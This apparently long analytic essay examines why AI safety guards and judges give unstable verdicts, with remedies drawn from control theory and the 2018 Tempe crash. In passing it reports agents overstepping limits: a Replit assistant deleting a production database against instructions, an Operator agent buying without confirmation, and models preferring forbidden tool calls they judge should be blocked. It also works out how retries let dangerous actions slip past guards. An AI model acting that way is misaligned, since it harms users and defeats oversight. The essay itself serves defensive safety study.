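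The evidence comes mainly from ten open models. Cost limited the tests of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28 to 30 requests each. The labels are also imperfect, since a human rater agreed with only 72 of the 105 checked. But all 13 models refused more readily when prompts stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure.

A single score describes some decisions poorly. Suppose a model reads a rule narrowly half the time and broadly the other half, and is confident of its verdict each time. Its verdicts could flip as often as a coin toss even though the case is not near a boundary under either reading. Reducing the noise in the score would not help, because the uncertainty is about what the rule means.

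### Rules with more than one reading

He and colleagues, whose work on the lift robot appeared earlier, measured this kind of uncertainty by the disagreement among a panel of "reasonable interpreters". An interpreter is reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical grounds for its approach, and reasons without contradicting itself. They calculated disagreement as Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the panel that gives each verdict. If nine of ten interpreters say that an answer complies with a rule and one says that it doesn't, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47. A five-to-five split gives 1, and a unanimous panel gives 0. Entropy gives small minorities fairly heavy weight. The nine-to-one split has 47% of the maximum entropy but only 36% of the maximum chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict.

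In the first experiment, a panel of five open models judged chatbot answers in 5,000 real conversations against rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. The researchers concentrated on the five of the 56 rules that had divided the panel most in a smaller sample. They set the judges to always pick the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the disagreement.

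They then told every judge to use the same method of interpretation, and repeated this for each of 12 methods drawn from American law. In a narrow reading, judges keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, while in a broad reading they consider the rule's purpose. Another method has them assume that no word is redundant. The table gives the average entropy.

| What the answer must do | No method | Narrow | Broad | No redundant words | Lowest of all 12 |
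|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Prescribing a method usually reduced disagreement, but much remained, and no method was best for every rule. Some methods also created new disagreements. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only the method that treats no word as redundant removed more disagreement than it introduced.

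Narrowing the set of permitted methods can increase the entropy of the verdicts, although He et al. argue that it cannot. If nine methods lead to one verdict and a tenth leads to the other, keeping only one method from each side raises the entropy from 0.47 to 1 bit. Agreement is guaranteed only if the remaining methods all lead to the same verdict and the judges apply them correctly.

### Rewriting the rule

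The second experiment changed the rules instead. One model, Qwen 2.5 32B, served as 12 interpreters by applying each method in turn, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. On the same 5,000 conversations, the average entropy for each rule fell from a range of 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewritten rule prohibited answers that "promote or condone" them. Interpreters could disagree about whether a soup recipe complies with the original rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly complies with the new one. The test conversations were a random sample of ordinary chatbot use, so much of the improvement may come from settling such irrelevant cases rather than hard ones.

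The rewrite also dropped a duty. Losing meaning in this way is the main danger of the method, since a rule that every possible answer satisfies would have zero entropy but be useless. One rewriting method used prompts alone and turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for a safety-promoting song or rhyme. Most of the seven human reviewers thought this method had preserved the meaning of only one of the five rules. The other method trained the rewriting model with a reward for agreement and for staying close to the original text. When the researchers trained it on all five rules together, most reviewers accepted all five results.

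These experiments show that how a model reads a rule can decide its verdict, but not how often the same model changes its reading between trials. He et al. suspect that models do this but did not measure it. *Thumb on the scale* found a near-zero correlation between disagreement on a panel and flips in the panel's rulings, which is a reason for caution, although that study concerned grading.

A formula from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, keeps the two kinds of disagreement apart. Let xₖ be the chance that rater k says a policy permits a case, and let x̄ be the average across raters. Then:

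4x̄(1 − x̄) = 4 × the average of xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4 × the variance of xₖ

The left side is twice the chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict. The first term on the right comes from raters' indecision, and the second from differences between raters. If ten raters each have a 50% chance of saying yes, the total is 1 and all of it comes from indecision. If five always say yes and five always say no, the total is again 1, but all of it comes from differences between raters. Asking one rater repeatedly would reveal the inconsistency only in the first group.

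Dong and colleagues also found that rule-writers can't safely judge a policy's ambiguity by how vague it sounds. They built a test set that included clear-sounding policies that divided simulated raters and vague-sounding ones that didn't. When language models rated the ambiguity of the text directly, they ranked these policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. It worked better to have simulated raters apply the policies to specific cases, though the resulting scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with human disagreement over 20 university speech policies.

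### Rules that conflict

A company's specification for a model contains many principles, and these can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, tested twelve models on over 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

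The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The three judge models included o3, which was also one of the five tested. All five answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate was higher with strong disagreement even though a wider range of answers gives more chances for at least one to comply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification is often at fault. In one example, models had to assume that users have good intentions but also withhold risky information, so both answering and refusing broke a principle.

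Difficulty could explain part of this link, because a hard request may make the models both disagree and make mistakes. The judges also disagreed, with each pair agreeing on only 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. The researchers attribute most of these disagreements to different readings of the specification. For instance, when a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

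Dong and colleagues cite a similar figure from a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues, in which different models applying the same principles agreed 73% of the time. Both figures show how much a verdict can depend on something other than the written rules, but neither measures how often a single model's verdict flips.

### Systematic and random error

A system can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, so it helps to know how much of its error is random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split error into bias², the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance.

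Two guards can each block 90% of 100 dangerous actions but make different kinds of error. If the first guard always misses the same ten actions, its error is entirely systematic and its verdicts never flip. Suppose the second guard has a 10% chance of missing each action. With squared error, its bias² on each action is 0.1², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so 90% of its error is random. A second look at each action would help only the second guard.

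The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks covered science, programming and multiple-choice safety questions. Randomness accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual, its errors were more random, though its accuracy was about the same.

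Unusually long reasoning is more likely a sign that a question is hard for the model than a cause of flips. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An operator might use unusually long reasoning as a warning, like a score near the boundary.

Larger models made fewer errors overall. Among the Qwen3 models, the random share of error fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. A rising random share doesn't necessarily mean more flips. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.08 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the random share doubles from 25% to 50%, even though the verdicts are slightly steadier.

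Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had well-defined right answers, and they warn that systematic error could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong objective. Their safety evidence is also limited, because on open-ended safety questions they measured how much the text of the answers varied, and the text can vary without the verdict changing.

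### Matching the remedy to the cause

Reducing noise is the right remedy when a system gives different verdicts on identical input and its usual verdict is correct. Making the numerical calculations reproducible removes one source of noise. Averaging several answers reduces random variation. In a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. Averaging over identical prompts does not remove the effect of a cue such as a company name, so the operator has to test for that effect by varying the cue.

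Clearer rules help when competent judges each apply the same rules consistently but reach different verdicts. Vague terms need definitions or examples, while conflicting principles need to be ranked. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a 2026 study of the people and models that label training data, makes a related distinction.

The study traces some disputed labels to mistakes in doing the task, which call for clearer instructions. Others came from gaps in the policy, which did not say, for example, whether a chatbot that dodges a harmful question has responded safely. If the system is missing a fact about the request rather than the meaning of a rule, it can ask for that fact. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, when prompts told models to resolve ambiguity first, the share of answers asking for clarification rose from 32% to 47%.

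Better judgment is necessary when the rule is clear but the system still can't tell safe cases from unsafe ones. This ability, called discriminability, differed greatly between the models Gupta and Tanwisuth tested but barely changed with the clarity of the prompt, so an operator with a weak model may gain more by replacing or retraining it than by rewriting its instructions. Reducing noise can do harm when discriminability is poor. If a dangerous action scores one standard deviation of noise below the blocking threshold, the guard blocks it 16% of the time. Halving the noise makes the guard's verdicts steadier, but it then blocks the action only 2% of the time.

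## What happens when an agent acts on verdicts that keep changing?

A chatbot whose verdict flips may answer a request one time and refuse it the next, but an agent acts on each verdict, and the effects of that action remain when the next verdict arrives. Unstable verdicts could therefore give a dangerous action many chances to be approved, make an agent switch back and forth between two behaviours, or interrupt a task that is safe only if the agent finishes it. No published study appears to show that changing safety verdicts from a language model or VLM caused harm in any of these ways. The argument that they could relies on simple arithmetic and on analogies with related failures in robots and a fatal 2018 collision that involved an older kind of system.

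### Does the verdict control the action?

A changed verdict can do harm only if it affects what the agent does. If a separate guard has to approve every action, a change from "block" to "allow" lets the action through. Verdicts and actions are less closely linked when an agent judges its own actions. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters scenarios in which a tool call was possible but broke a stated policy. They asked each model either to judge the call or to choose its next action. In some cases, a model correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred to make it.

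The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push the judgment towards "block". At the standard strength, this reduced the preference for the forbidden call by at most 3.6% of the reduction produced by an equally strong change aimed directly at that preference. The figure stayed below 11% at every strength they tried. In one model, Mistral Small 3.2, the choice of action did shift strongly when the stated verdict changed from one label to the other. Changes in an agent's own verdict can therefore affect its choice of action, at least in that model, but a steady "block" does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the forbidden call. Chen and colleagues measured preferences among listed actions, not what the agents did over a whole task.

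### Repeated chances

If a guard wrongly allows a dangerous action 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks 20 attempts in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance that the action gets through at least once is therefore 64%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the guard would have to wrongly allow only about 1 attempt in 2,000.

An agent can get repeated chances at approval without anyone attacking the system. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guard explains each block to the agent, which then proposes a revised action from the same state. This continues until the guard approves a proposal or the agent runs out of attempts. The explanation may lead the agent to propose a safer action, or to describe the same action in a way that looks safer. Because the agent can try again after a block, a single mistaken approval is enough for a dangerous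 action to be carried out. With a limit of five attempts, a 5% error rate on each attempt would let a dangerous action through 23% of the time.

These figures change if the errors are correlated. Each guard in the table wrongly allows 5% of dangerous actions on the first attempt, but the guards differ in how their errors are spread across actions.

| How the errors are spread | Gets through within 5 attempts | Within 20 | Within 100 |
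|---|---|---|---|
| Every action has a 5% chance | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| Half of the actions have a 10% chance, the rest none | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| One action in 10 has a 50% chance, the rest none | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One action in 20 always gets through, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Real errors seem to be partly correlated. In Heverin's test of reworded requests, failures were concentrated on certain requests, but the models still refused most rewordings of them. A guard's errors are probably less correlated when an agent revises its proposal each time than when it resubmits the same one, because new wording gives the guard different cues.

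Correlation between repeated verdicts on the same action protects most actions but makes the remaining failures repeatable. Anyone who finds an action that gets through can use it every time. The four guards in the table can't be distinguished by their average error rate, so an evaluator has to submit the same actions repeatedly to tell them apart.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a guard wrongly blocks 5% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 64% of safe 20-step tasks at least once.

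### Switching back and forth

Suppose a guard checks a robot's movement at every step and blocks it with probability 0.9, independently each time. Two successive verdicts differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A run of 100 steps has 99 successive pairs, so the verdict will change about 18 times on average. If the robot should have stayed still throughout, it will make about nine separate movements, most of them one step long.

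Neighbouring camera frames are nearly alike, so their errors may well be correlated. A correlation of r between neighbouring verdicts multiplies the expected number of switches by 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.9, the guard switches about twice in 100 steps. It still allows about ten of them on average, but in runs of about 11 steps.

Whether isolated errors or long spells of errors are worse depends on the action. If each step moves a robot arm 2 centimetres, an isolated error lets it move 2 centimetres before the guard stops it again, while an 11-step spell lets it move 22 centimetres. Deleting a file takes only one step, so scattered errors are worse because they create more separate opportunities to do it. A guard can therefore become more dangerous for some tasks even if it flips less often.

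Switching can also cause problems when both behaviours are acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes walking robots with two control programs, one that learns the task and one that takes over near dangerous states. Frequent switching between them can limit what the robot explores and slow its learning. *Reason--Imagine--Act* (2026) describes a driving agent that uses a DeepSeek language model and has a short memory of recent decisions, partly to stop it from repeatedly starting and abandoning lane changes. This design choice does not establish that such switching causes collisions.

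*CARE Drive* (2026) tested a VLM that decided how a simulated car should behave behind a cyclist. The software asked for each decision twice, with a third vote available if the answers differed, and the two answers agreed in every scenario. This is only modest evidence of stability, because two answers would agree about 90% of the time even if the model gave its usual verdict only 95% of the time. The test also did not show whether a verdict would hold throughout a manoeuvre, because each pair of answers concerned a single decision.

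### Two safe plans that are unsafe together

For example, a car might be waiting to cross a road when another vehicle is 5 seconds away. The car must travel 12 metres to clear the other vehicle's path. If it accelerates steadily at 2 metres per second squared, it will be clear after about 3.5 seconds, with 1.5 seconds to spare. Staying behind the line is also safe.

Suppose the car sets off, but its verdict flips to "unsafe" after 1.5 seconds, when the car has travelled 2.25 metres and is moving at 3 metres per second. Braking hard takes another half-second and leaves it stopped 3 metres past the line. If the verdict flips back at that instant, the car needs 3 more seconds to get clear, so it finishes just as the other vehicle arrives. If it pauses for even one second before restarting, it will still be in the way. The two flips make a collision likely, even though either of the original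 plans would have been safe.

Stopping a car is safe in some places and dangerous in others, and blocking an action in software can also do harm. Suppose an agent changes a database password and must then update the programs that use it. Leaving the old password in place is safe, and so is completing both steps. But if the agent is blocked after the first step, the programs lose access to the database.

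In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argued that some hesitation of this kind is unavoidable. In his example, a driver stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must decide whether to cross before the train. A driver who arrives early enough will be on the far side when the train comes, and one who arrives late will still be waiting. If the car's position at that moment varies continuously with its arrival time, some arrival times in between must leave the car on the track. A rule such as "stop when in doubt" does not solve the problem, because the driver must still decide whether there is enough doubt. Lamport describes a driver who starts, hesitates, and perhaps switches several times between the brake and the accelerator.

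Random disturbances do not solve the problem either. They make it impossible to keep the driver undecided on purpose, but they are as likely to push the driver into indecision as out of it. The dangerous range of arrival times may still be extremely small. In a separate note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport suspects that such indecision causes serious accidents, but the paper leaves the question open.

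Computer engineers face the same difficulty when a circuit must turn a continuously varying voltage into a 0 or a 1. They give the circuit a little extra time, because the chance that it still hasn't settled on either value falls exponentially with time. Extra time alone would not help an agent that judges the situation afresh at every step, because it reaches a definite verdict each time but may reverse it at the next step. The range of risky cases can also be much wider than in Lamport's argument, since it includes every case close enough to the boundary for noise to change the verdict.

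### Robot plans that follow different intentions

Robots can have this problem even when nobody asks them for a safety verdict. Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They usually plan a short series of actions, carry out the first part, and then plan again. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives an example in which one plan takes a robot arm above an obstacle and the next takes it below. The robot needs seven time steps to compute the new plan, and by then the arm is already following the old one. Jumping to the new plan would require extreme acceleration, while averaging the two produces poor movements.

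Planning less often reduces such jumps but makes the robot slower to respond to new information. The jumps can also happen when the scene hasn't changed. Many of these models start each plan from fresh random noise, and *SEAM* (2026) explains that two successive plans can therefore use incompatible strategies, such as grasping an object from above and then from the side, even when the images are similar.

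*IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how these models learn. People may demonstrate the same task in different ways, but each person usually sticks to one way during a demonstration. A model that sees only the current image cannot tell which way it has already started. For instance, a robot holding a slice of bread may be about to put it in a pan or return it to a plate.

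If M intentions fit the image equally well and the model picks one at random each time, two successive plans will follow different intentions with probability 1 − 1/M, even if each plan is reasonable by itself. That is 50% for two intentions and 75% for four.

Lian and colleagues built 12 simulated tasks around such ambiguous moments. They trained a model, IntentVLA, that also receives a compact summary of the previous 16 images, which cover about half a second.

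| Model | Average success on the 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 9.0% |
| Plus the last 4 images | 10.4% |
| Plus 4 images spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| IntentVLA | 45.8% |

The researchers also measured the mismatch between overlapping plans as the average squared difference between their actions for the same moments. IntentVLA's mismatch was 17.6% lower than that of the model in the third row. That model also saw some history, so the figure doesn't show the full effect of adding history.

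In a test with real robot arms, the models had to put four snacks into a bag. A model that uses only the current image can start towards one snack and then turn to another. Over 50 trials, such a model bagged an average of 1.20 snacks, compared with 1.86 for IntentVLA, which bagged all four in only three trials.

Past images do not always help. Adding them lowered success from 83.0% to 70.8% on a simulated task of putting a spoon on a towel, where the current image shows nearly everything the robot needs. Lian and colleagues also report that extending the history from 16 images to 24 lowered average success on the 12 tasks from 45.8% to 43.7%, and suggest that older images can add outdated evidence. However, they calculated the two averages differently, and if every task counts equally, the longer history scores about 46.2%, slightly better than the shorter one. All of these tests measured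 whether robots completed tasks, not whether they acted safely.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

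| Seconds before impact | What the system took the pedestrian for | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Alternating between the previous two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
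| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. The pedestrian was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but the system did not predict that she would be even partly in it until 1.5 seconds before impact.

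A steadier classification might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had just kept the same classification and had a little tracking history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it could have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement only if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

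With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms. Such a delay can stop a vehicle from reacting to a momentary error, but here it used up most of the remaining time. The system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking only to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

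The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against their complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving.

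After the collision, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the classification changed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran newer software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber said the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But this version included many other changes and classified her correctly early on, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the history would have helped.

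Uber's system in Tempe was a perception system that classified objects, not a language model judging whether an action was safe. The comparison with today's models concerns what a system loses when it starts again. Vasileva's dashcam monitors had no record of their earlier answers, but each input included five seconds of video, which still showed how a pedestrian had moved. Uber's system had discarded that evidence.

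### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Evidence on whether current agents behave consistently comes mainly from tests of ordinary tasks. Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency formula appeared earlier, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, after an earlier study had found only those 26 free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it.

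Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The order can matter for safety, for example when an agent needs to check a customer's identity before changing a booking.

Smaller models often matched or exceeded larger ones in consistency. Lunardi and colleagues, however, found that among larger models answering multiple-choice questions, greater accuracy went with greater consistency. The findings may differ because a capable agent has more ways to carry out a task, so its actions can vary more.

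Over the two years covered, overall reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. An older measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has a pass^5 of 59%.

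Safety improved more clearly. An LLM judge checked the agents' work for violations such as unauthorised changes, wrong payments and missing identity checks, and found markedly fewer in the work of the most recent leading models. Most violations were low or moderate in severity, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits a severe violation (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious harm.

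Rabanser and colleagues also cite real incidents. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These incidents show that agents can do damage when they ignore a limit, but the researchers' account doesn't suggest that a changing verdict caused either one. To establish that cause, investigators would need a record of the agent's verdicts before the action, like the log that the NTSB obtained from Uber, and evidence that a steadier verdict would have prevented the harm.

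## Can thresholds, delays and repeated votes steady the verdict?

If a thermostat switched the heating at exactly 20°C, a slight draught could make it turn on and off every few seconds. Many thermostats avoid this by using two temperatures, for example turning the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and leaving it as it is in between. Using one threshold to enter a state and a different one to leave it is called hysteresis. An operator could use hysteresis in a guard, make the guard wait before changing its verdict, take several votes, or pass uncertain cases to a person. These methods can reduce flips, but they also make the agent rely on older information, which may no longer be true.

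### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a guard scores the risk of an agent's next action from 0 to 1, and its scores over six steps are 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.51. With a single threshold at 0.50, the guard switches between allowing and blocking five times. If it starts blocking at 0.50 and stops only when the score falls below 0.40, it allows the first step and blocks the other five, so it switches once.

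Both versions of the guard first block at the second step, because the release threshold has no effect until a block begins. Lowering it does increase blocking afterwards, since the second version also stops the actions that scored 0.49 and 0.47. Raising the blocking threshold to 0.60 instead would also steady the verdicts, but the guard would then allow all six actions.

The table uses the noisy-threshold model to illustrate the trade-off. It compares a single threshold at 0.50 with the pair at 0.50 and 0.40 over a long run, assuming independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step.

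| Score without noise | Steps blocked, one threshold | Steps blocked, two thresholds | Switches per 100 steps, one threshold | Switches per 100 steps, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 16% | 50% | 27 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 96% | 50 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 84% | 99.8% | 27 | 0.3 |

Actions that belong just above the blocking threshold benefit most, because the guard now rarely lets them through. The guard does much worse on an action at 0.45, which it should allow. It blocks that action half the time and still switches often, because noise can push the score past either threshold. A wider band would reduce the switching further but block more safe actions.

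Hysteresis can also protect against repeated attempts. As calculated earlier, a guard with a 5% error rate has a 64% chance of letting a dangerous action through within 20 independent attempts. If the release threshold is one standard deviation of noise below the blocking threshold, each retry after a block succeeds only 0.4% of the time, and the chance over 20 attempts falls to about 12%. This works only if the guard can recognize a reworded proposal as the action it just blocked, which requires some memory.

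The method can also create inconsistency. Two robots could give the same kitchen a score of 0.45 and reach opposite verdicts because one saw a child leave a minute ago. That difference may be sensible, since the child could come back, but it is harder to defend if the earlier high score came from one blurred frame. When there is little noise and the correct score lies between the thresholds, one mistakenly high score can keep a safe action blocked indefinitely.

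A band also has to be wider than the score changes it is meant to ignore. In the diffusion models that *D²-Monitor* covered, scores rarely crossed the boundary unless they were already close to it, so a narrow band might have prevented most of the flips. A misleading cue can move a score much further, as the company names did in the insider-trading experiment.

### Waiting before the next switch

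A dwell time is the minimum period a system must spend in one state before it may switch. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, describes a version in which a timer starts at each switch and prevents another until it runs out. It was originally used in machines with several controllers and a supervisor that chooses among them.

Switching between controllers that each work well alone can drive a system ever further from its target. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) starts from this known fact. For example, each controller might bring the system back along a flattened spiral, which moves away from the target during part of every turn. A supervisor that switches at the wrong moments can join the outward parts of two spirals and never reach the inward parts.

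Switching slowly enough prevents this. The proof gives each controller its own measure of how far the system is from the target. While a controller is running, its measure shrinks at a rate of at least γ. At a switch, the next controller's measure of the same state may be larger by a factor of up to μ. The shrinking outweighs these jumps if the average time between switches, τ, satisfies:

τ > ln μ / γ

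If the measure halves every second and can quadruple at a switch, the supervisor must wait more than two seconds between switches on average. Hespanha and Morse's main result is that this average is enough, so some waits can be shorter. In any period of length T, the supervisor may switch up to N₀ + T/τ times, where τ is the average wait and N₀ allows for a short burst of switches. With N₀ = 3 and τ = 2.5 seconds, it may switch seven times in ten seconds.

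Hysteresis can slow a supervisor's switching without a timer, because the supervisor replaces the current controller only when another performs better by a set margin. Morse, Mayne and Goodwin (1992) applied this kind of rule to families of adaptive controllers in *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control*. Earlier proofs that such systems are stable relied on the switching eventually stopping, but noise can keep it going forever. Hespanha and Morse proved that a version with a proportional margin can keep switching slow on average even with noise, so the switching does not have to stop.

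*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) describes a supervisor that picks controllers partly at random, in a way that makes switches as unlikely as possible. Even rare switches can follow each other immediately, so the design adds a dwell time, a minimum interval between switches.

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) extend the theory to AI agents that choose among controllers while a machine is running. The system settles more slowly when the agent spends time reasoning and using tools. In the example above, a delay that halved the settling rate would double the necessary wait to four seconds, so a slower agent should switch less often. They also show how a hysteresis band can guarantee a dwell time. If the score's rate of change is limited, the time between switches is at least the width of the band divided by the maximum rate.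 For example, a score that moves by at most 0.02 per step needs at least five steps to cross a band from 0.40 to 0.50.

A guard built on a language model does not meet the assumptions behind these results. The results require every controller to be stable by itself, but neither verdict is safe as a permanent policy, because always allowing lets dangerous actions through and always blocking can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. The guard's score also has no known maximum rate of change, because one new sentence can move it from low to high in a single step.

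The formulas also need a measure of distance from a target and a rate at which the system approaches it. A robot arm has both, but a task such as answering customers' emails has no obvious equivalent. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their bounds may be hard to verify for language models, and their analysis leaves out errors in interpreting language. Even a proof of stability would show only that the system eventually returns to its target, which doesn't help if one wrong step has already deleted a file. The theory gives a reason to worry about rapid switching, but operators can't use it to work out how long a guard should wait.

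Waiting can be dangerous even in the systems that the theory was made for. Hespanha and Morse note that in nonlinear systems, a fixed dwell time can let the state grow without limit before the supervisor can act. A household robot's guard would face a similar problem if the dwell time applied to both verdicts. If a child walked in just after the guard had released the robot, the guard could not stop it until the timer ran out.

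*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a robot with a fast controller and a more cautious one. A required wait, called the dwell time, applies only to switching back to the fast controller. A guard could likewise block at once and wait only before lifting the block. Uber's test car instead delayed the safety response, waiting a second before braking in an emergency.

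### Little evidence from AI systems

No published study appears to have tested hysteresis or dwell time on the safety verdicts of a language model or VLM. The nearest examples apply them to other decisions. *Eureka* (2026) uses two thresholds to stop a system of AI agents from alternating between general and specialised modes when its estimates of each mode's cost are noisy. Eslami and Yu tested their conditions on simulated systems with only a few variables.

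Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that checks each movement planned for a robot arm against a written rule such as "avoid the milk box". Switching abruptly from the planned movement to the safest one made the arm jitter, so they made the switch smaller instead of delaying it. When the filter rejects a movement, it samples at least 100 alternatives and chooses the one closest to the plan among those it rates as safe.

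The arm still tended to jitter in front of obstacles and fail to finish its task. In one test, the arm had to move a block to a goal without touching certain objects. A filter that used camera images reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but successful deliveries fell from 100% to 40%.

Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven VLMs whether images showed the robot breaking a rule. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of 250 violations, and two others recognised none. The researchers therefore defined violations by measured distances instead. Hysteresis would do little for the two models that missed every violation, because they already gave the same verdict on all of those images.

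### Averages and votes

Averaging several scores reduces noise, but the average takes longer to respond to a real change. If the errors are independent, the average of four scores has half the noise of one. Suppose the risk score is 0.2 in an empty kitchen and jumps to 0.6 when a child walks in. A guard that averages the last four scores gets 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.5. With a threshold of 0.50, it blocks at the third frame instead of the first. If the frames are half a second apart, the robot keeps moving for an extra second. Using the latest score to block and the average only to release would avoid that delay, but a single noisy score could then trigger a false alarm.

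Voting works on verdicts instead of scores. The guard judges the same action several times and adopts the majority verdict. If each vote is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, a five-vote majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time.

| Chance that one vote is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
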